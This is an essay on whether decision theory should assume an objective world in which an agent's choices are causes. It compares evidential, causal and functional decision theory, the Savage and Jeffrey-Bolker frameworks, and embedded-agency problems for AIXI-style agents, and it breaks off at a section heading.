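# Whether decision theory should assume an objective world in which the agent's actions are causes

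## The question, and the decision theories it divides

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and statisticians share most of its tools: probabilities for what the agent believes, utilities for what it wants, and a rule for combining them. They usually also assume that the agent lives in an objective world, that its choices cause things to happen there, and that it could have chosen otherwise. In most everyday problems, the rival theories of rational choice give the same advice, so these assumptions don't come into question. In a few unusual problems the theories give conflicting advice, and philosophers who try to explain why soon end up arguing about the assumptions.

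Newcomb's problem is the best known of these. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and the agent knows all of this.

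People who take one box will nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both will nearly always leave with $1,000. On one view, the chooser is responsible only for the $1,000, since the predictor alone decided about the million. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, treats it as central that whether the million arrives is "causally independent of what I do now". The prediction could even be made during or after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* illustrates the appeal of this view by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque box. If you asked the friend which choice would leave you richer, the answer would be "both", whether the box was full or empty.

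The opposite view is that one-boxers get the million so reliably that it would be perverse to ignore this when choosing. Leslie (1991) imagines having already played twenty thousand times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as possible, with the prediction right every time. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

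### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually attack a problem like this by computing expected utilities. An *option* is one of the actions the agent is choosing between. A *state* is a way the world might be that the choice does not affect. An option and a state together fix an *outcome*, and a utility is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent takes the option with the highest average. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, with dollars standing in for utility:

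| | Forecast was one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast was two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The requirement that the choice should not affect the state is important and easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons badly about an exam. He thinks that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a state when studying affects it. Better states would describe how the result depends on studying: he passes either way, he fails either way, or he passes only if he studies. Studying is worthwhile in the last state, and if he finds that state probable enough, he should study. Lewis calls a complete description of this sort a *dependency hypothesis*. It specifies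 how everything the agent cares about does and does not depend causally on its present actions.

The reasoning that fails for the student looks much better in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The student's dominance argument fails because his studying influences his result, whereas the agent's choice does not influence the forecast. But the forecast is still probabilistically dependent on the choice, and many readers thought this defeated the dominance argument when Scientific American (1974) published the puzzle. The rival theories disagree about whether a state must be causally or probabilistically independent of the agent's choice before the agent may hold it fixed.

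### Two ways of supposing

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the option whose performance would be the best news. Its formula weights each state by its probability conditional on the option:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

A is the option, the sum runs over the states S, and P(S | A) is the probability the agent would give to S on learning that it does A. Conditional probability registers evidence of every kind, whatever lies behind it. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so with a 99% reliable predictor the sums come out as follows:

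- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the option it expects to cause the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the choice does not affect. In Lewis's version the formula is:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Here the sum runs over dependency hypotheses K, and the probability of each K is the same whichever option the agent is considering. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If *p* is 1%, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000; if *p* is 99%, they are worth $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of *p*, so a CDT agent doesn't need to estimate *p* before taking both boxes.

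There are other versions of CDT. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that the agent should use the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", instead of the probability of S given A. Gibbard and Harper (1981) built a theory on that suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, starting from the idea that it is rational, when weighing a major decision, to ask what would happen under each act. Brian Skyrms instead separated the factors an agent may influence from those outside its influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these versions as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold, and in Newcomb's problem they all favour taking both boxes.

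EDT and CDT therefore differ in *supposition*, the way an agent revises its probabilities when it imagines taking an option. An evidential agent revises them as if it had learned that it took the option, while a causal agent imagines taking the option with everything outside the option's influence held fixed. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives both formulas, which differ only in the direction of a slash.

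The theories conflict in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. The agent has some confidence that the prediction is correct if it one-boxes, and some confidence that the prediction is correct if it two-boxes. Lewis showed that the theories conflict once the average of the two exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the thousand to the million. With these prizes the threshold is 0.5005, so Newcomb's problem can't be dismissed on the grounds that it requires an infallible predictor.

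Each side thinks the other misunderstands the purpose of choosing. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981) objects that EDT commends "managing the news", or arranging to receive good news about matters one cannot control. One-boxers reply by asking why two-boxers end up so much poorer if they are the rational ones. Two-boxers answer that the predictor gave them worse options. They had to choose between nothing and $1,000, and they took the $1,000, while one-boxers could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum.

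*Two-boxing is irrational* points out that that answer relies on a comparison with something that did not happen. Once an agent expects to two-box, it expects to get a thousand dollars, and the only aim it can cite for two-boxing is to get more than it would have got by one-boxing. The paper concludes that no intelligible aim supports two-boxing at that point. A causal decision theorist is unlikely to be persuaded, since on this view choosing well consists in comparing what one gets with what one would otherwise have got. The dispute is therefore over whether there is a fact about what the other choice would have brought, and whether that fact matters more than what the agent expects to follow each choice. Two-boxers need both to be true.

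### The twin and the lesion

The *twin prisoner's dilemma* is one of two companion cases that recur in this literature. An agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and both know that they reason alike. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

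A CDT agent defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does and cannot change the twin's choice. An EDT agent cooperates, because cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the forecast. Lewis concluded that the two puzzles are the same, since the most reliable way to predict a person is to watch what a replica does in the same predicament. A fellow prisoner is also a replica, though usually a poor one, and even a poor replica can pass the 0.5005 threshold. Lewis thought this answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too outlandish to learn from, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

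The *smoking lesion* problem favours the causal side. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion develop the cancer 1% of the time. An agent that cannot tell whether it has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking were a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining a sure sign of its absence, the evidential sums would be the same as in Newcomb's problem: $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining. On the standard reading, then, an EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does not affect whether it has the lesion, and this seems obviously right to most people.

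Some evidentialists dispute the standard reading. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence its act could supply, so smoking gives it no further bad news. This argument is usually called the "tickle defence", after the craving that the agent notices before acting on it. The argument also makes EDT recommend two-boxing, and it requires more self-knowledge than many agents have.

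*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. An FDT agent therefore treats the forecast and the twin's choice as depending on its own choice, but treats the lesion as independent of it.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
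| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |

### Four claims in one picture

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow summarizes causal decision theory (CDT) as the advice to improve the world in which you find yourself, and evidential decision theory (EDT) as the advice to give yourself good news about the world. The summary is fair, and its causal half makes three assumptions that it helps to consider separately: that there is a world, that you have a place in it, and that you have the power to improve it.

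The *external-world claim* is that there is a world whose facts do not depend on the agent's experience or point of view. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full or empty whatever the agent thinks, which is why the friend on the other side can see which it is. The *embedding claim* is that the agent and its choices are part of that world and subject to its laws. A predictor can study such an agent, whereas a being outside nature might be much harder to forecast. The *causal-influence claim* is that the agent's choice is a cause of outcomes in that world and is worth making for that reason. Two-boxers rely most on this claim, because it is their reason for counting the thousand and ignoring the million. The *open-alternatives claim* is that more than one option is really possible at the time of choice.

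Some of these claims can be true while others are false, though people tend to accept or reject them together. For a ghost who watches a real street but can touch nothing in it, the external-world claim is true, but the embedding claim is false. The causal-influence claim is also false, since nothing the ghost decides makes any difference to the traffic. A sorting machine whose program and inputs settle every movement of its arm is part of the world and causes things to happen in it, but only one movement was ever possible for it. Another case is an experiencer with no external world, only a stream of sights and sounds with nothing behind them, who can direct its attention and has different experiences as a result. It may have open alternatives, and even preferences among them, though there is no external world for its choices to affect. A god who sends weather from outside nature would have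 causal influence without embedding.

The claims are only partly separate. The embedding and causal-influence claims both mention the world, so they fail if the external-world claim fails. The open-alternatives claim could still hold, because it does not mention the world.

The sorting machine depends on *determinism*, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. Philosophers sharply distinguish determinism from causation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes, so a determined choice can still be a cause. Determinism also doesn't support the student's reasoning about the exam, because even if the past has fixed that he will pass, it may have fixed that he will pass by studying.

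In the strict sense, an option is "really possible" only if it could occur given the actual past and the actual laws, and determinism leaves only one such option. But decision theory may not need alternatives that are open in this sense. Schwarz compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. The person falling will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, whereas the hiker's turn to the left or right depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires and on how these combine into a decision. Schwarz argues that this dependence is the control decision theory needs, and that a fully predictable agent can have it. As an example, Schwarz points to artificial intelligence researchers, who routinely apply decision theory to agents whose actions they can predict from the internal design and the inputs.

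A related dispute concerns what a person must believe to deliberate. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet held that deliberating commits a person to believing in libertarian freedom, the kind that determinism excludes. Daniel Dennett and Tomis Kapitan held that deliberation requires only that the options be open as far as the person knows, which is compatible with determinism. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* sets out this disagreement, and *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* defends the view that a person can rationally deliberate while believing that determinism is true.

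An example in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) seems to favour the weaker requirement. In it, neuroscientists have implanted a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime and that they won't make you do anything out of character. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. The paper argues that prediction and decision stay distinct even here. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. If that is right, an agent can be sure what it will do and still have something to decide.

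### What a theory asserts and what its agent believes

Someone who has spent their whole life wired to a machine that feeds them illusions can still follow causal decision theory. Suppose the machine shows them two boxes and a predictor who has already left. They assign a probability to the opaque box being full, believe that their choice cannot affect it, calculate the expected utility of each option, and choose both boxes. The formula needs their probabilities and utilities, none of which has to be accurate.

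A decision theory can itself assert an objective world in which actions are causes, or it can only require its agent to have beliefs about such a world. CDT is usually the second kind. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, describe it as "couched in terms of what the agent believes", and not in terms of how the world actually is. The formal definitions fit this description. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, define a decision situation by the available acts, the dependency hypotheses, the outcomes, the agent's degrees of belief and the agent's utilities. The agent divides its belief among the dependency hypotheses, and the calculation can be carried out even if all of them are false.

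This makes CDT's assumptions more modest than they first appear, but CDT still requires a good deal of the agent. An agent with no notion of causal dependence could not form a dependency hypothesis, and so could not use the formula. Price and Liu add that, on the standard understanding, the agent's beliefs are about *objective* causal relations, whose nature we can grasp without first knowing what it is rational to do. EDT requires only that the agent treat its options as evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it with "weaker metaphysical assumptions". FDT instead requires beliefs about where the agent's own decision procedure is running, but Yudkowsky and Soares stay neutral on what a procedure ultimately is. They describe the scenarios an agent imagines while weighing its options as tools in its head, like notes on scratch paper, rather than possible worlds that exist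 independently of any mind.

The distinction also helps classify arguments about determinism, which is a problem for CDT because a determined agent who imagines acting otherwise must imagine a different past or different laws. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, concludes that CDT requires agents to disbelieve in determinism. If Pruss is right, the requirement concerns only the agent's beliefs, so a CDT agent could deliberate properly in a deterministic universe if it wrongly believed that determinism was false.

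A theorist who relies only on the agent's beliefs still faces two problems. One is the argument from winnings. Yudkowsky and Soares rank decision theories by the average utility their followers could expect over repeated trials. To do so, they describe a situation with real boxes and a real predictor and work out what would happen to each kind of agent. This ranking cannot be based on the agent's own beliefs, because the deluded person would give themselves as high a score as anyone.

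The other is the list of options. Suppose an agent believes that its options are A and B, when in fact they are A and C. Schwarz argues that decision theory should not recommend C, because the agent has no idea that C is an option, and should not recommend B either, because B is not in the agent's power. A hiker at the junction who counted flying away as an option might well find that it had the highest expected utility, but the hiker would not be irrational for staying on the ground. Schwarz therefore counts something as an option only if some decision available to the agent would bring it about. Whether a decision would do so depends on the agent's body and surroundings, and the agent can be wrong about it. An account like this assumes, before anyone computes an expected utility, that the agent is in a world where its decisions are causes.

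## Whether the agent belongs inside the world the theory describes

A hiker working out which routes are possible has to consider their own legs as well as the ground ahead. But formal theories of choice often leave out the chooser. The best-known framework, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 and revised in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), describes the agent's surroundings but never the agent. A rival framework, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, treats the agent's acts as facts like any others. This fits better with the claim that the agent belongs inside the world, but adopting the framework does not settle the choice between EDT and CDT.

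### States, outcomes and acts

Savage begins with a set of states and a set of outcomes. A state is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", so exactly one state is correct, which decision theorists call the *true state*. The agent doesn't know which state is true and can't influence which one is. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The agent chooses an act and gets the outcome that act assigns to the true state.

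In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), going for a stroll without an umbrella is the function that assigns "very comfortable stroll" to the dry state and "miserable wet stroll" to the rainy one. Taking the umbrella assigns "comfortable stroll" to both.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey six axioms, there is a probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes such that, for any acts f and g:

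f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s))

Here f ≽ g means that the agent likes f at least as well as g, and the sums run over the states s. The agent ranks acts as if it were calculating their expected utilities. Only one P fits the preferences, and only one u fits them once a zero point and a unit are fixed.

The proof derives beliefs from preferences among bets. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. The axioms constrain these preferences enough that only one set of probabilities matches them.

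To get this much out of preferences, Savage needs the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, which the philosopher John Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. The two states and three outcomes in the umbrella example give nine functions, and only two of them are the strolls just described. Another assigns "miserable wet stroll" to both states, including the dry one. More detailed outcomes make this problem worse. One axiom requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state, so if lemonade is nicer on hot days, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". The agent must then also rank an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when it is cold.

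*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) relaxes one of these demands, Savage's assumption that every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. The paper shows that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent isn't indifferent between them and that utilities are assigned only to finite gambles.

### What the states must be independent of

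The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts numbers on the case of the student who argued against studying. Here are the student's utilities:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. If the probability of passing is *p* whether or not the student studies, studying is worth 9*p* − 8 and not studying is worth 7*p* − 2, so not studying is better at every value of *p*. But the student expects to pass with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise. With those probabilities, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth −0.6.

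Savage's framework gives the same answer once the student switches to better states. Assuming that studying never makes the student fail, the probabilities are:

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only by studying (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 | 0.1 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 | −0.6 |

Theorists disagree about what was wrong with the original states. The *Decision Theory* entry at Encyclopedia.com requires that the agent not believe it can causally influence which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that the states be probabilistically independent of the acts, because otherwise one of Savage's axioms, the *sure-thing principle*, is unreasonable.

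Under the sure-thing principle, an agent comparing two acts ignores any state in which they have the same outcome. Suppose two acts both lead to something splendid unless E happens, and one of them makes E less likely. That act can be preferable even if its outcome is slightly worse when E happens. If the splendid outcome is replaced with a dreadful one, the agent has reason to switch to the other act, but the principle forbids switching.

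The principle requires states to be probabilistically independent of acts. *Lecture 3*, from a summer school in Munich, observes that Savage's formalism has no good way to express this condition because it assigns no probabilities to acts. This is awkward for a theory meant to derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences, because whoever draws up the table must already know one of those beliefs, namely which states the agent considers independent of its acts.

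### One algebra for acts and everything else

In Jeffrey's theory of 1965, propositions do the work of states, outcomes and acts. "It will rain", "I will get wet" and "I will take the umbrella" all belong to a single *algebra*, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". The agent has a probability and a desirability for each proposition it thinks possible, and an act is simply a proposition that it can make true. If the propositions pᵢ are the mutually exclusive ways for p to be true, then:

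Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

There is a neater way to write this. Let v(A) be the desirability of A multiplied by its probability. Then v is a *signed measure*, which means that it adds up over incompatible propositions as probability does, but can be negative. Desirability is the ratio of the two:

U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

Suppose the student thinks they are equally likely to study or not. Studying and passing has probability 0.45, and studying and failing has probability 0.05, so v(study) is 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.1, as before. For not studying, v is −0.3 and the ratio is −0.6. The student didn't have to look for states that were independent of studying, because the calculation uses probabilities conditional on each act. The probability of studying also cancels out, so if it were 0.8 instead of 0.5, v(study) would be 0.08 and the ratio would still be 0.1.

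Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave the conditions under which preferences have a representation of this kind. They replace the sure-thing principle with *averaging*, which requires that if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" is neither better than both nor worse than both. They also include *impartiality*, an axiom Jeffrey defended by admitting, "The axiom is there because we need it."

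Nobody has to rank hot-weather lemonade on a cold day in this framework, since impossible propositions are not ranked. But preferences no longer determine beliefs. The scale can be set so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Then, if desirabilities are bounded and the number *c* is small enough, P′(A) = P(A) + *c* × v(A) is also a probability function, and v(A)/P′(A) ranks propositions exactly as U does. Yet two propositions that were equally probable under P can have different probabilities under P′. This is a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from choices. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to fix what someone believes.

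### Richness and austerity

In 2025 the forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* used these differences to argue for Jeffrey–Bolker. It derives two tests for a framework from the embedding claim. *Richness* requires a framework to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself. *Austerity* requires it to include only events that the agent thinks are really possible. According to the post, Savage's framework fails richness because "I will choose f" is not among the states, and it fails austerity because the agent must rank impossible acts, while Jeffrey–Bolker does much better.

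The starting point supports richness less directly than it seems to, because a thermostat is part of the physical world but has no beliefs about itself. Richness matters only for an agent that has beliefs about its own acts. For such an agent the case for richness is good, since a framework that cannot express those beliefs describes the agent's thinking incompletely. But a ghost outside nature could also have beliefs about its own future, so passing the richness test doesn't commit anyone to the embedding claim.

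One commenter replied that Savage's framework can also be rich if its users stretch the definitions of "state", "action" and "consequence". That is true, but stretching them makes austerity harder to satisfy. If "I will study" is part of a state, not studying still needs an outcome in that state, so the student must decide how good it would be not to study in a world where they study.

Austerity is persuasive in the lemonade case, but the formal version excludes every event with probability 0, and another commenter objected that such events can happen. If a physical constant could take any value in some range, each exact value may have probability 0 even though one of them is correct. Jeffrey–Bolker avoids this problem by having no propositions about exact values. But an agent may wonder about an exact value, and the framework can't represent that thought, so it is less rich.

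Excluding an event causes more trouble when the event is one of the agent's own options. A student who is certain they will study assigns probability 0 to not studying, so the desirability of not studying would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A commenter defending the post accepts that austerity rules out some counterfactuals, but suggests that the useful ones are about the future. For example, someone who discovers that there was $100 in the room they didn't enter, and says "I should have entered room B", may be working out which room to enter next time. This explanation works for repeated choices, but not for a choice the agent faces only once.

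### Probabilities for one's own acts

Jeffrey–Bolker requires the agent to have probabilities for its options while it is still choosing among them. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that a deliberating agent should have such probabilities, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". One reason is that bets on the agent's own choice stop measuring its beliefs. If someone offers the student a bet that pays $10 for studying, the student can win by studying, so accepting the bet shows what the student plans to do rather than how likely the student thought it was.

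Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, argues that people can assign probabilities to the options they are deciding between, and that this is a problem for attempts to use Savage's theorem to show that rational beliefs must obey the probability axioms. The person with a chip in their brain, who predicts a lunchtime walk and still has to decide on it, supports Elliott's view. The objection that people can't have such probabilities is also less of a problem for Jeffrey–Bolker than one might expect, because an option's probability cancels out when its desirability is calculated, so any probability above 0 gives the same desirability.

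The framework has a bigger gap in how it handles control. "I will take the umbrella" and "it will rain" are propositions of the same type, and nothing in the algebra marks the first as up to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to assessing one's own options from a third-person perspective. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* acknowledges in a footnote that, in one author's view, the usual framework needs additions before it can represent how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something.

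*FixDT*, a forum post about "fixed-point decision theory", illustrates how hard it could be for an agent with no special category of actions to learn what it can control. A robot's motor might turn on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will, so "on" and "off" are both self-fulfilling beliefs, and the robot adopts the one with the better results. But the robot must first learn that the motor responds in this way. Suppose it gives weight to a false hypothesis that shifts its beliefs towards "off". If it settles on "off", the motor stays off, which fits the false hypothesis perfectly, so the robot never finds out that it could have turned the motor on. The post offers this as a reason for pessimism, not as an impossibility proof.

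### States that the agent constructs

A framework can avoid impossible acts without putting the agent's acts into an algebra. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) start with things people actually choose, such as buying 100 shares of IBM, and *tests*, which are yes/no questions about the world. They combine these into simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google." They describe the decision problem without states or outcomes, and the agent needs preferences only among the programs under consideration.

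The main axiom is a version of *cancellation*. It applies to two equally long lists of programs that, whatever the test results, lead to the same basic choices the same number of times. However the programs are paired across the lists, the agent must not like every program in one list at least as well as its partner while strictly preferring at least one to its partner. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with complete preferences satisfies this axiom if and only if it can be represented as maximizing expected utility for some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. The states can be the combinations of test results that the agent considers possible.

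Sometimes the representation needs states that the agent cannot describe. Suppose an agent prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, prefers the shares to $0, and has no tests in its language. If $50,000 and $0 are the only outcomes and there is only one state, the shares must be as good as one or the other. Adding a second state solves the problem, because the shares can then yield $50,000 in one state and $0 in the other. An observer might say that Google is a good investment in the first state and a bad one in the second, but the agent's language cannot express this difference.

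States can even be impossible. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues in 1982, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they saw survival figures, and 44% did when they saw the equivalent mortality figures. *Constructive Decision Theory* treats "68 of 100 patients are alive after a year" and "32 of 100 are dead" as separate tests, which an agent may fail to connect. Such an agent can still maximize expected utility over states in which one is true and the other false, though no real hospital could be in such a state. This weakens the case for treating Savage's true state as an independent fact. It doesn't give utilities with no fundamental world-states behind them, because the tests are still questions about a world and the agent doesn't choose the answers.

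### Agents that stand outside their environment

Researchers in artificial intelligence have criticized a similar separation in their own models. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. It considers a vast class of environments that computer programs can describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates these weights based on what it perceives. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

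Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. None of the environments AIXI considers can overwrite its policy. AIXI is also harder to compute than any of these environments, so none could contain it.

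In the *Embedded Agency* sequence, published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why choosing an action is harder for an agent that is part of its environment. Choosing the best action means maximizing some function of the action, and that function is easy to write down when the agent connects to its environment only through fixed channels. It is harder to write down for an embedded agent, which is smaller than its environment and may have copies there, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The agent may also be able to work out what it will do.

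Their *five-and-ten problem* shows what can then go wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof of "taking the $5 gives me $5, and taking the $10 gives me $0", it takes the $5. That makes the sentence true, because "I take the $10" is then false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. The agent can prove all this about itself, so it can prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, any sentence for which this can be proved is itself provable. So with enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

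One remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally and unpredictably, so that it learns what each one leads to. But an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might fail to foresee a single random theft, but would not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

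The obvious repair for AIXI is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, Joint AIXI, and proved that it can fail in a trivial environment where each reward equals the action just taken, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability its model gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards 0, whereas in the original AIXI's model it never falls below a fixed positive number. The proof relies on adversarially chosen actions that Joint AIXI might never take, so nobody knows whether it learns well in reasonable environments. The model's probabilities can also sum to less than 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments.

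*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies another weakness in Joint AIXI, which is probably too hard to compute to fall within the class of hypotheses it considers. Its actual history may therefore match none of them. *Reflective AIXI*, an earlier design from MIRI researchers, avoids this with an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to the same oracle. The agent and its possible environments are then equally hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embedding, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

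### Either framework, either decision theory

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a kind of evidential decision theory. Jeffrey's original theory was evidential too. But an agent that sees itself as part of the world doesn't have to follow evidential decision theory. A framework describes what an agent believes and wants, and a decision rule then picks an option, so either framework can be used with evidential or causal decision theory.

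In Savage's framework, everything depends on which kind of independence the states must have. In the usual table for Newcomb's problem, the states are the two possible forecasts, which are only causally independent of the choice. The following states are probabilistically independent of it:

| | Forecast is right (0.99) | Forecast is wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
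| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

These are EDT's figures. A causal decision theorist will object to the states, because once the predictor has made a forecast, the agent's choice determines whether the forecast is right. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces both theories with one formula, which gives EDT if the states must be probabilistically independent of the agent's choice and CDT if they must be causally independent of it.

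The Jeffrey–Bolker framework also accommodates both EDT and CDT. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, so that the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full. EDT compares the desirabilities of the two acts and again gets $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. CDT can use the same algebra and the same probabilities, but it weights the outcomes by the unconditional chance of a full box, which makes one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

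The evidential values don't depend on the agent's prediction of its own choice, but the causal values do. If the agent were 90% sure of one-boxing, the box would be full with probability 0.892, and the causal values would rise to $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing. So if Levi and Spohn are right that a deliberating agent has no such prediction, a CDT agent needs another source for its probability that the box is full.

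In 1999, Joyce proved a very general representation theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in its formula. The discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise accepts that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework can accommodate causal theories, although a strict reading of austerity might exclude some of them. The Jeffrey–Bolker algebra does not distinguish what an act causes from what it merely indicates, so a causal decision theorist who adopts it has to add that distinction.

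## Whether causal decision theory needs causation to be objective

Causal decision theorists have to distinguish what an act causes from what it merely indicates, and that distinction may not be found in physics. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1912) argued that philosophers should drop the word "cause" altogether. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survived only because people wrongly thought it harmless.

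His main example was gravitation. If you know the positions and velocities of a group of bodies at one instant, the equations give their positions at any other instant, earlier or later. The future determines the past in exactly the same sense as the past determines the future, and nothing in the equations marks one state as the cause and another as the effect.

Russell also doubted that an ordinary event could guarantee another. You put a penny in a slot machine and expect a ticket, but an earthquake might wreck the machine first. A cause that guaranteed the ticket would have to include everything that could interfere, which would make it so detailed that it would almost certainly never happen twice. *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) illustrates this with 26 billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, and B rolls away. You can't work out B's motion from Newton's laws and A's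 motion alone, because it also matters that the other 24 balls stayed out of the way.

Russell considered it a tautology that we can't affect the past, since people define an effect as something later than its cause. He added that if our present wishes were different, the past would have been different too, because the past shapes our wishes. If he was right, a two-boxer who insists that the choice can't affect the forecast is partly just stating a definition.

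### Effective strategies

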